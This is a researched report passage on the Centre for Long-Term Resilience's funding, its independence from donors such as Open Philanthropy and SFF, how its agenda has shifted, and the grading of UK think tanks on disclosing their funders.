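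CLTR has taken positions that could be awkward for organisations its donors support. In 2023 it argued for reporting rules that would have applied to companies like OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Open Philanthropy was not yet a direct donor to CLTR and may have favoured such rules itself. Stronger evidence would be a paper that Open Philanthropy opposed, published after August 2024 and followed by a renewal of the grant. The grant agreement would also help if it shows when Open Philanthropy pays each instalment and whether it can stop paying early.

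### CLTR's agenda over time

The topics CLTR worked on did not visibly change after August 2024. It continued its work on AI incidents and AI tools for biology, both of which it had begun before the grant.

The clearest change in CLTR's focus, its move away from climate change, came before Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant. An older EA Forum entry, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, gives CLTR's focus as AI, biosecurity and climate change. By September 2022, CLTR's published proposals covered AI, biosecurity and risk management, and it now places extreme climate impacts outside its focus. The 2024 grant cannot explain that move, but SFF was CLTR's main named donor at the time.

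SFF's preferences are one possible reason for dropping climate change. Another is that climate change was less neglected, as *Future Proof* had argued, and a small staff cannot cover everything. Board minutes from 2020 to 2022 might show which reason mattered more.

CLTR could also keep writing about AI while moving its staff from regulation to technical safety, or from present misuse to future accidents. Its internal plans for the years before and after the grant, with the number of staff on each project, would be better evidence of such a shift than its website.

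### Disclosure and British practice

British law does not generally require think tanks to name their donors, so campaigners publish grades to encourage disclosure. openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* rates think tanks from A, the most transparent, to E, and asks journalists not to repeat an opaque organisation's claim to be "independent" without question. Another scale, described in On Think Tanks' *Think tank transparency in the UK as urgent as ever*, gives four stars out of five if outsiders can work out who the main donors are.

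Wilkins graded 107 think tanks and similar bodies on how fully they disclose their income. An A* means an organisation lists all its income in exact amounts, and an A means it does so for every source above £7,500. A B allows broad bands instead of exact sums, a C means at least one source above £7,500 is undisclosed, and a D means the organisation names no funders or amounts. According to Wilkins, only 32% revealed all their funders above £7,500. In a poll of 1,036 British adults for the study, 59% thought think tanks were not transparent about money and 19% thought they were.

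CLTR is probably not in this ranking, since it does not appear in about 104 of the 107 entries. Its absence is not a bad grade, because Wilkins drew mainly on a 2018 list that predates CLTR, openDemocracy's 2023 list, and organisations notable enough for a Wikipedia page. Under the same rules, CLTR could have earned no more than a C for that year because of the large gift from an unnamed foundation.

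Wilkins points out that full disclosure is easier for organisations with one large donor than for those with many. CLTR has few large donors, so it could easily publish a complete list, unless it has promised some of them anonymity.

Outside checks have also become less regular. *The Ratings*, by Who Funds You?, says the project stopped trying to assess as many think tanks as possible after 2024 because it lacked the resources. It now concentrates on the most influential ones and those with the worst records.

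Open Philanthropy and CLTR both published Open Philanthropy's grant. SFF's awards were also public, but the early ones were harder to trace because they appeared under the name Alpenglow. A careful reader could still find most of CLTR's large donors, but not what share of its income they provided.

It is less clear what officials knew. They could have looked up the same donors, but may not have done so before reading a briefing or inviting CLTR to a workshop. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these omit the organisations' funders and most meetings with junior civil servants. CLTR's brief to DSIT in spring 2024 and its invitations from officials would show whether anyone asked about its donors, or whether CLTR named them unprompted.
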